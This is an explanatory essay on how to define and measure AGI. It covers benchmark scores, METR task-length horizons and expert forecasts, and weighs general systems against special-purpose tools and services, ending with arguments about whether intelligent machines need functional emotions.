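The total rose by 30 points between the two models, but neither could store any new long-term memories. A new employee learns her colleagues' names and how her boss likes reports to look, but GPT-5 would have had to read these things again in every new conversation.

Critics say that an average hides how serious this is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The ordinary mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57 percent, but the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root, is zero. The ordinary mean is useful for tracking progress, while the geometric mean is closer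 to what an employer would find if the job required all ten abilities, so neither is the single correct average.

Most people may also be unable to score 100 percent. The sample questions include ones on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of well-educated adults would get both wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues meant to include only abilities that such adults frequently have, but someone can have most of these abilities and still lack some.

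GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and its successors would probably do better at reasoning and vision, but improvement in memory is more doubtful. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still listed memory and continuous learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A machine with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 percent and still not be an AGI by this definition. Gary Marcus co-wrote the paper, so at least one prominent sceptic has endorsed a standard that a machine could meet.

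### Percentages and percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system that translates is compared with people who can translate. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the emerging level of AGI.

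It is surprisingly hard to place Astra on this scale. AGI Society lists the results that OpenAI reports for it:

- 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench

These scores are percentages of tasks, whereas Morris's levels are percentiles of people. Astra is competent at the kind of work in AutomationBench if the median skilled worker would complete 30 percent of it under the same conditions, but not if that worker would complete 80 percent. Placing Astra on Morris's scale therefore requires skilled people's scores on the same tasks, across a range wide enough to count as general.

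In mathematics there is less room for doubt. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. He found it with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted it.

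IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Even with this guidance, a system that can make such advances is near the top of Morris's scale in one field.

Present systems may be much less capable in some areas than in others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A plausible reason is that a computer can check a proof, which lets developers train a model on huge numbers of problems by trial and error, but no program can check whether wedding guests enjoyed themselves.

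People also tend to add up the achievements of different systems. AGI Society gives the example of OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed it within days of the claims about Astra, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The best results from several models show what the industry can do, but an AGI would have to do it all as one system.

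### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long each one takes.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
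3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a human. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes, but it will fail at such tasks half of the time. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of just under an hour and an 80 percent horizon of only about 15 minutes.

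A simple curve with a gap of roughly that size is

Pr(success) = H / (H + t)

where H is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time a person needs. Suppose H is 40 hours, a working week. The model then succeeds at 80 percent of ten-hour tasks, 95 percent of two-hour tasks and 99 percent of 24-minute tasks. A 50 percent horizon is a reasonable guide if somebody can check the result cheaply and throw away the failures. For filing tax returns, the 24 minutes would matter more.

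By May 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above that. Estimating a horizon, the task length at which a model fails half of the time, requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If the model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Long tasks are also expensive to time because METR has to pay experts to spend days on them.

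METR has since extended its measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), relying partly on The Information, writes that recent models including Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. He adds that the human completion times for many of the new long tasks are estimates, and that no model matched people on open-ended work that needs judgment.

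Critics have long complained, for example in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* now provides evidence to support them. Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks, and that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research.

The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its coding agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). The agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. With a horizon of 40 hours, the simple curve above predicts about 93 percent for a three-hour task and 87 percent for a six-hour one. OpenAI's figures instead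 imply a 50 percent horizon of slightly under three hours on its real work, less than a tenth of the figure that Faisal reports for METR's tests.

The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. A METR task comes with everything the model needs, while a task at OpenAI may depend on a lot of existing code and on unwritten decisions. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now assign harder tasks, progress has been greater than the figures show. Even without adjusting for that, the success rate since March has doubled from 23 percent on the shorter tasks and risen from 13 percent on the longer ones. Naam's complaint about slow growth concerns the 80 percent horizon, which he says grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

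Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training and 72 percent at answering technical questions, but only 29 percent at building environments for training and testing and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers told the company that the main ideas behind Astra had come mostly from people.

Agents used by OpenAI's researchers still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a colleague a morning. This weakens the claim that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Agents might do better in an ordinary office, because research at OpenAI is harder than many jobs, but OpenAI's researchers also know better than almost anyone how to use them.

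### Work with hands and wheels

When Elon Musk took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (quoted in NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, but companies with billions of hours of driving data still don't have a car that can drive itself anywhere. He added that they also don't have a robot that comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

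One reader answered, fairly, that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is the same point as the one about Astra's training before it played ARC Prize's games. Another reader pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers. A 2025 study by researchers at the taxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But a machine can be safer than people at a physical task and still be less general. Waymo's taxis work only in areas the company has prepared for, while a person who learned to drive in Phoenix can also drive in Naples.

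LeCun's examples are relevant to only some definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, and Morris and colleagues require only non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work, and cooks, nurses, builders and drivers do a large share of the world's paid work. If robots remain as clumsy as LeCun says, a machine that did all office work might still not meet OpenAI's definition.

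### The case that it has already happened

The most careful argument that AGI already exists is Chen, Belkin and colleagues' (2026) *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* seven months before Astra. The four, two of them philosophers, conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

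Chen and colleagues do not require an AGI to be perfect, know everything or surpass humans, since we do not require perfection or complete knowledge of people. They assess machines as we assess one another, by accumulating evidence. Johnson of UC San Diego summarises this evidence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary science, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers.

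The argument works well against critics who ask for more than any person could do. Marcus answered Huang's claim by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They counted success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Most people can do some of the ten, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. But the list also includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, and a machine could fail at those and still be at human level. Marcus and Brundage did, however, publish their list more than a year and a half before Astra, so they could not have fitted it to the results.

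The comment is weaker where it treats evidence about machines like evidence about people. If a girl wins a medal at the mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she can also remember yesterday's lesson, notice when she is confused and learn the rules of a card game, because these abilities go together in people. They don't go together in the same way in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. We may therefore learn little from an examination about a machine's abilities outside the subjects tested, even if we would learn a lot about a person's.

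Chen and colleagues can reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. That is true, but we would not expect her to manage in most jobs, and several definitions of AGI are about what a machine can do or learn to do. They make a good case that some machines have a broad intelligence that we should compare with our own, but it doesn't establish that a machine can do, or learn to do, nearly everything that people can.

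### What the experts expect

The wording of an expert survey can matter as much as the choice of experts. For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, though journalists sometimes cite the result as a vote against AGI itself. A respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2035 could have given the same answer.

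In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and critics and enthusiasts could each cite a date from the survey to support their position.

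For a panel whose results it published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI more strictly, as a system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, in 2047. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent.

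People who run AI companies expect it much sooner. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 his estimate was around 2030, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come in 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide recounts. He knows what his laboratory is working on, which most survey respondents do not. He also sells AI, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. His definition is also less strict than the Institute's, because it requires a machine to do any cognitive task that people can do, but not to outperform nine in ten professionals at all of them. Part of the 20-year gap between his forecast and the panel's therefore comes from the difference in definitions.

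## Whether special-purpose systems would be enough

Even if Hassabis is right and a human-level machine arrives in 2028 or 2029, people may have little use for it. For almost any single task, engineers can build a system that works better or more cheaply than a general machine would. A translation program doesn't need to drive, and few people would pay extra for one that could. If a suitable system exists for every task, generality seems to add nothing. Marcus therefore wants companies to concentrate on specialised tools.

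A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is generality just a bag of capabilities*, offers a test based on this objection: if we had every specific ability expected of AGI, but in separate, narrow models, would we lose anything of value? Nobody seems to argue that generality is valuable in itself, so its defenders have to name something useful that the narrow models would fail to do, or would do at greater cost.

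### What AGI researchers concede

AGI researchers accept much of the case for special-purpose systems. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, call some narrow programs "extremely successful at what they do", and Voss acknowledges that making a system adaptable makes it much less efficient. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the most efficient solutions are almost always specific to one problem. If a conventional program has a method for finding the best answer and enough time to run it, he would use that program rather than an AI, since learning helps only when a system doesn't already have a way to solve the problem.

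Wang and Goertzel gave their main reply in 2007, in the opening chapter of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted AGI for situations with no ready-made solution, either because conditions keep changing or because nobody knew in advance what the problem would be. There they hoped for flexibility rather than the best possible answer. They did not expect AGI to replace special-purpose tools, and *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* accordingly treats the two kinds of research as complementary.

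Wang compares a general system to a pair of hands. For any job, somebody can design a tool that works better than bare hands, but a box containing every tool cannot replace the hands. He proposes a general "core" with information about what each special-purpose tool requires and should achieve. The core chooses a tool, runs it and checks the result. If no tool fits, it works out a passable answer itself. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote its own programs for the maze game.

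Wang thinks that having the tools pass work to one another without a core would be inefficient and inconsistent, because their designers start from different assumptions. For example, one program might treat a diagnosis as certain while the next requires a probability. But engineers often connect dissimilar programs by agreeing on formats beforehand, and this works well as long as the tasks stay the same. Wang's argument, too, therefore depends on how often new kinds of task come up.

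He overstates that argument when he says that a system with only problem-specific solutions cannot handle new problems, even ones similar to the old. This was true of many hand-written programs, but a spam filter that has learned from examples can classify new emails. It fails when the task changes, for instance from classifying emails to answering them.

### Expert systems and common sense

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy examined what happens when an expert system, a program that contains specialists' knowledge of one subject, reaches the limits of that subject. His main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, matched the answers against its rules, and recommended antibiotics. In its own field it scored better than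 practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

However, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died first from loss of fluids. MYCIN couldn't account for this because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. It also couldn't estimate when a patient might go home or predict what would happen if he took penicillin. Scientists came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so someone would have had to add it by hand.

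McCarthy called such programs "brittle". They are hard to extend beyond their original purpose, and they usually don't recognise their own limits. MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked. A physician, for example, would have known to treat the patient's diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's good scores are therefore evidence of what a narrow program can do for a competent doctor, but little evidence of what a collection of narrow programs could do alone.

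This is a strong argument for having common sense somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the machine. McCarthy himself said that many useful programs work without common sense, and gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples. A chess program needs no information about anything outside the game.

Language models now have much of the knowledge that MYCIN lacked, and any leading model would mention fluids for cholera. They learned it from text on almost every subject, which supports the case for broad training. But these models still can't do everything people can, so the need for common sense does not by itself show a need for AGI.

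### Many services or one agent

A more ambitious version of the special-purpose approach is meant to cover new tasks as well. K. Eric Drexler called it Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Its abstract contrasts this model with the older idea of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. In Drexler's model, each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs.

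When somebody wants a task done that no existing service performs, other services develop a new one. They might turn the request into a specification, collect data, train a model and test it before people approve its use. Rohin Shah writes in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary of Drexler's 210-page report, that the central idea is to look at how people would develop general intelligence. In Drexler's account, they would do so through research and development, which services can increasingly automate.

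Drexler therefore disputes the need for one general agent, but not the value of generality. If his services could produce a new service for any task, the whole collection would meet Wang and Goertzel's 2007 definition of AGI, although no single part would. He also prefers bounded services for safety reasons.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own would beat tools that only advise. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and carry it out. People are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will often outcompete one that doesn't. Branwen also expected agents to learn better than tools that learn from a fixed set of data, because agents can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem.

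His first argument supports autonomy more than breadth. A share-trading program can act without supervision even if it can only trade. A general agent has an advantage only when the delegated job spans several fields. For example, if a manager asks for a new office to be ready by June, the agent may have to compare leases, read building regulations and deal with a supplier who has gone bankrupt.

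Some jobs are hard to divide among special-purpose services. Suppose a customer complains that a parcel is late and mentions that it contains a suit for a funeral. One service classifies the complaint as a delay, and another offers a refund in ten days. The second service receives no information about the funeral because the form passed between them has no field for it. A single agent handling the whole case could send another suit by courier.

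Drexler could answer that services should pass on the full record, or that a coordinating service should manage the case. Either would help, but a coordinator that understands every case and decides what to do next is hard to distinguish from a general agent. The remaining difference is that it works on one case at a time, with limited resources and authority. Those limits may matter a great deal for safety, but the coordinator would still need broad abilities.

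Drexler later revisited his report in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years* and concluded that his model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had developed very differently from what he had expected. Companies do divide large jobs into bounded tasks, much as he proposed, but they often give all the tasks to the same general model, with different instructions for each.

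### How many systems it would take

The case for a general system depends on how many kinds of task people want done and how often they want each one. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and people request the nth most common kind in proportion to 1/n. They would then request the most common kind twice as often as the second and 100 times as often as the hundredth. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern, but applying it to tasks is only an assumption.

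If engineers build one system for each of the k commonest tasks, the share of requests they cover is

H(k) / H(1,000), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

Since H(100) is about 5.19 and H(1,000) about 7.49, the first 100 systems cover 69 percent of requests. The other 31 percent would take 900 more systems, each handling, on average, a twentieth as many requests as one of the first 100.

Whether an extra special-purpose system is worth building depends on its cost. Suppose people make a million requests a year, each special-purpose system costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, and each saves $10 every time it handles a request in place of a general machine. A system then needs 5,000 requests a year to pay for itself, and only the 26 most common tasks get that many. Those tasks account for just over half of all requests, and the general machine would handle the rest. If special-purpose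 systems cost a tenth as much, 267 would pay for themselves and cover 82 percent of requests. This calculation favours the general machine because it assumes one has already been built, and developing one could cost far more than all 1,000 special-purpose systems.

The results also change a great deal with the assumed pattern of requests.

| How common the nth kind of task is | Number of kinds | Share covered by 100 systems |
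|---|---|---|
| All kinds equally common | 1,000 | 10% |
| Proportional to 1/√n | 1,000 | 30% |
| Proportional to 1/n | 1,000 | 69% |
| Proportional to 1/n² | 1,000 | 99% |
| Proportional to 1/n | 1,000,000 | 36% |

Whether special-purpose systems are enough may depend on the place of work. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asks why engineers can build robots that assemble intricate machinery but not robots that help with ordinary housework. He answers that conditions in factories are constrained, while the objects and activities of everyday life vary endlessly. A home might therefore need thousands of special-purpose systems, while a factory may need only a few.

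The illustration also treats each request as separate. Suppose instead that a job combines five tasks, each drawn independently according to the 1/n pattern. The 100 systems could then complete the whole job only about 16 percent of the time (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16). The true figure would probably be higher because the tasks in a job tend to be related, but a gap in coverage still matters more when tasks depend on one another.

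Two further assumptions in the illustration favour the special-purpose systems. One is that the list of 1,000 tasks never changes, which leaves out the new problems Wang and Goertzel had in mind. The other is that every request has the same value, although a rare task, such as responding to a new disease, can matter more than thousands of common ones. But people could handle the 31 percent of requests that the systems don't cover, as they do now.

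### What direct comparisons have found

Finance provided an early test. In March 2023 the information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About half of its training text was financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, gave GPT-4 several of the same public tests. The table also includes smaller models trained for one kind of task. All scores are out of 100.

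| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |
| Judging whether a financial text is positive or negative | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks, most clearly on the questions that required several steps of calculation. Training a model for finance as a whole was therefore usually not enough to beat a better general model. Training for one narrow task still worked on the tasks involving headlines and names, where small models trained that way easily beat both.

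The comparison doesn't show that breadth itself made GPT-4 better, because OpenAI used about 100 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for its model, by Epoch AI's estimate. But a bank choosing between the two would not care why GPT-4 was better. OpenAI could afford the larger training run partly because it could spread the cost over customers in every industry.

Medicine produced a similar result. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 further on medical material, and it scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. In November 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2 percent for GPT-4, which had no additional medical training. They used a method called Medprompt, which works in three steps:

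1. It finds solved questions similar to the new one and shows them to the model.
2. It has the model write out its reasoning before answering.
3. It repeats the question with the answer options in different orders and takes the most frequent answer.

The solved questions were medical, so Nori and colleagues had moved some of the specialisation from the model into the software around it. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor, so it had an interest in the result.

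In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publicly available medical models with the general models they were built from, so that each pair was the same size. They chose the best prompt for each model. On medical questions, the medical language models did better in only about 12 percent of comparisons and worse in 38 percent, while the rest showed no clear difference. This suggests that much of the extra medical training added little, at least for answering examination questions. It may have added more for work such as summarising patients' notes.

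In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its own systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The first was a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming and a hand-written strategy for generating many programs, grouping similar ones and choosing which to submit. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, just enough for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions. The newer o3 model scored 396 within the normal limit without the hand-written strategy. It had learned to write simple test programs and check its answers against them. Since o3 was also a more advanced model, the result shows that general progress can quickly make specialised engineering obsolete, but not that the engineering was useless when OpenAI did it.

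Small models have done better when the task is narrow. In 2024 Justin Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, a company that sells tools for customising models, adapted ten small open models to 31 tasks each, and the 310 resulting models beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points. GPT-4 still did better on some broader tasks, such as writing Python programs. The comparison somewhat favoured the small models, because each had been trained on examples of its task and GPT-4 had not.

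Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, used such results in 2025 to argue that small language models are the future of AI agents. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times to do a job, and many of the calls are for repetitive tasks, such as putting a request into a fixed format. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They proposed recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones and training a small model for each group, while keeping larger models for work that needs broad reasoning or conversation. They thought small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the calls in three existing agent programs. These figures are estimates, not experimental results.

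In terms of the earlier illustration, they want to lower the cost of special-purpose systems until many more of them pay for themselves. But their small models begin as general language models, which developers then narrow. This is a rough commercial version of Wang's 2006 proposal to build a general-purpose "child" that would grow into a special-purpose "adult". The main difference is that the narrowed model has usually stopped learning.

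Special-purpose systems have a much larger advantage in some fields. IBM lists Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, among the systems that outperform all people at one task. In a 2020 competition to predict newly measured structures that the organisers had withheld, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable with laboratory measurement. AlphaFold had about 170,000 known structures to learn from, an exact measure of success and a design that reflected the geometry of proteins. A language model can find a protein's shape more accurately by running a program like AlphaFold than by predicting the shape itself.

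Chess is similar. When OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general language models in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at around 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500. Later language models may have narrowed this gap, and a general model can always play well by running a chess program.

### When each design wins

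A special-purpose system is usually the better choice when people need the same task done very often, the task changes slowly, and developers have plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It is also better when the system has to answer quickly or run on a cheap device. A general system is better when requests are rare or unpredictable, or when a job spans several fields and details from one part matter in another. Cheaper training makes more special-purpose systems worthwhile, while a better general model can make an existing one obsolete, as happened to BloombergGPT.

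Most organisations can use both general and special-purpose systems. A general model could read a biologist's question, run AlphaFold to predict the protein's shape, and explain what the result means for her experiment. Each program would do its part better than the other could. This resembles the arrangement Wang described, in which a general core uses narrow tools.

None of these comparisons involved a human-level AGI. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at most financial tasks, yet it scored only 27 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Its success is evidence that narrow tools are not always enough, but also that a machine can provide many of the benefits of breadth while falling far short of a human mind.

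A supporter of AGI therefore has to compare it with a broad commercial model that can use special-purpose tools and ask a person for help. Suppose such a model can handle 97 percent of an office's requests. An AGI would also handle the remaining 3 percent, which might include learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience. This would save the cost of keeping someone available to handle those requests and to catch the ones the model attempts but gets wrong. If nobody can tell in advance which requests the model will get wrong, a person may have to check all of them, so the last 3 percent could be worth much more than its share of the requests.

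## Whether a capable machine must have emotions

A machine that could take over an office's last few requests might also be harder to work with than the software it replaced. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, points to the cash machine, which hands out money at any hour of any day. An intelligent being may be tired, busy, grieving or annoyed with you. If your wife is angry, he says, even "What time is it?" might not get an answer. He remembers his secretary and colleagues from the corporate world and wishes they had been "heartless robots". His argument goes like this:

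1. Real intelligence comes with moods, feelings, opinions and motives.
2. In most cases, people do not want moods and feelings in a machine.
3. So in most cases, people do not want a machine with real intelligence.

The conclusion follows only if "moods and feelings" means the same thing in both premises. Whether people dislike emotion in machines can wait. Scaruffi states flatly that intelligence requires emotion ("You can't have real intelligence without that baggage"), but all his examples are people, so they show only that intelligence and moods occur together in one species. He also complains that people sleep, fall ill and take lunch breaks, but this doesn't show that an intelligent machine would have to do the same. To support his claim, he would have to find something about intelligence itself that requires emotion.

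### Expressed, functional and felt emotion

In her Oxford University Press interview, Boden said that emotions usually involve conscious feelings but are also information-processing mechanisms. They evolved in creatures with many motives, to schedule actions when goals conflict. The word "emotion" can refer to the feelings, the mechanisms or the outward signs, and Scaruffi's claim means something different in each case.

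| Sense | What it would mean for a machine to be afraid | What Scaruffi's claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Its words, tone or behaviour look like fear to people | An intelligent machine must show emotion |
| Functional | An internal state does some of the work of fear, such as making the machine drop a task to deal with a danger | An intelligent machine must have states that rank its goals and direct its attention |
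| Felt | It consciously experiences fear | An intelligent machine must be conscious |

A capable machine does not have to express emotion. A good poker player shows none, and a recorded announcement can sound cheerful without any intelligence. Developers can also change the emotional style of a program's output without changing its abilities much. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on both sides of the dispute, rates this kind of control as "mature". A human-level machine would have to recognise emotion, since jobs such as a receptionist's require telling a frightened patient from a bored one. But just as a doctor can diagnose a toothache without having one, a machine can recognise an emotion without having it.

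Nobody knows whether the claim about felt emotion is true. Boden said that hardly any philosophers or psychologists claim to understand conscious experience, and that we therefore cannot say whether a computer could have it. If Scaruffi made the claim true by definition, by refusing to call anything without feelings intelligent, his conclusion would not apply to a machine that did all the work of an intelligent person but felt nothing. That machine would still be an AGI under most definitions.

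That leaves functional emotion, for which researchers have offered real arguments.

### One mind with many goals

Herbert Simon gave the main argument in 1967, replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had said that computer programs lacked the emotions and complex motives of people. A mind has many needs but can attend to only a few things at once, and the world may change before it finishes what it is doing. Simon concluded that a mind must have a way to stop working on a goal, for example when a result is good enough or repeated attempts have failed, and a way to interrupt one goal for a more urgent one. He listed sudden events such as loud noises, bodily needs such as hunger, and troubling memories as causes of interruption, and noticed that these are also occasions when people become emotional.

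Sloman and Croucher (1981) extended the idea to machines in *Why robots will have emotions*. They described emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb processes that other motives have started. Sloman (1990) summarised the argument in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group. He wrote that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives in an unpredictable world needs mechanisms that can "incidentally" produce emotional states.

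The word "incidentally" is important because many readers thought the 1981 paper claimed that intelligence requires emotions, a misreading Sloman has complained about. He meant that intelligence requires certain mechanisms, which can also produce emotional states as a side effect. Similarly, a large city needs a road network, which will sometimes have traffic jams, but the city does not need the jams. Boden, by contrast, counted the scheduling mechanisms themselves as the functional part of emotion, so by her definition a machine with many goals needs functional emotion, rather than just being liable to have emotions as it is by Sloman's.

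A program called MINDER shows how such scheduling works. It simulates a nursemaid looking after several babies, who move about unpredictably. She has to feed them, watch them, keep them away from ditches and rescue any that fall in, but she has only two hands and can't be in two places at once. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, described an early design, and Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, reported a working program that implemented part of a later one. The basic scheme is as follows:

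1. Simple routines run all the time, each watching for one kind of problem, such as a baby near a ditch. A routine that detects a problem creates a goal, such as moving the baby away.
2. The goal receives an "insistence", a quick estimate of how important and urgent it is.
3. A filter compares the insistence with a threshold. Goals below the threshold get no further attention for the moment, so they do not disturb what the nursemaid is doing.
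4. When a goal passes the filter, slower routines decide whether she should act on it at once, postpone it or drop it.

The threshold can change. It might be low when the nursemaid has little to do and high while she is lifting a baby out of a ditch. Suppose that importance and urgency each run from 0 to 10, that insistence is one multiplied by the other, and that the threshold is 20 in quiet periods and 60 during a rescue. (These numbers, and the multiplication, are invented for illustration.)

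| Demand | Importance | Urgency | Insistence | Gets attention in a quiet period | Gets attention during a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another baby is at the edge of a ditch | 10 | 9 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| A baby is hungry | 8 | 4 | 32 | Yes | No |
| Nobody has checked on a baby lately | 5 | 2 | 10 | No | No |

If the urgency of feeding the hungry baby reaches 8 while it waits, the insistence rises to 64 and the demand gets attention even during a rescue. Boden added that some goals can be returned to later and others can't. A baby can still be fed late, but there is only one chance to catch it before it falls.

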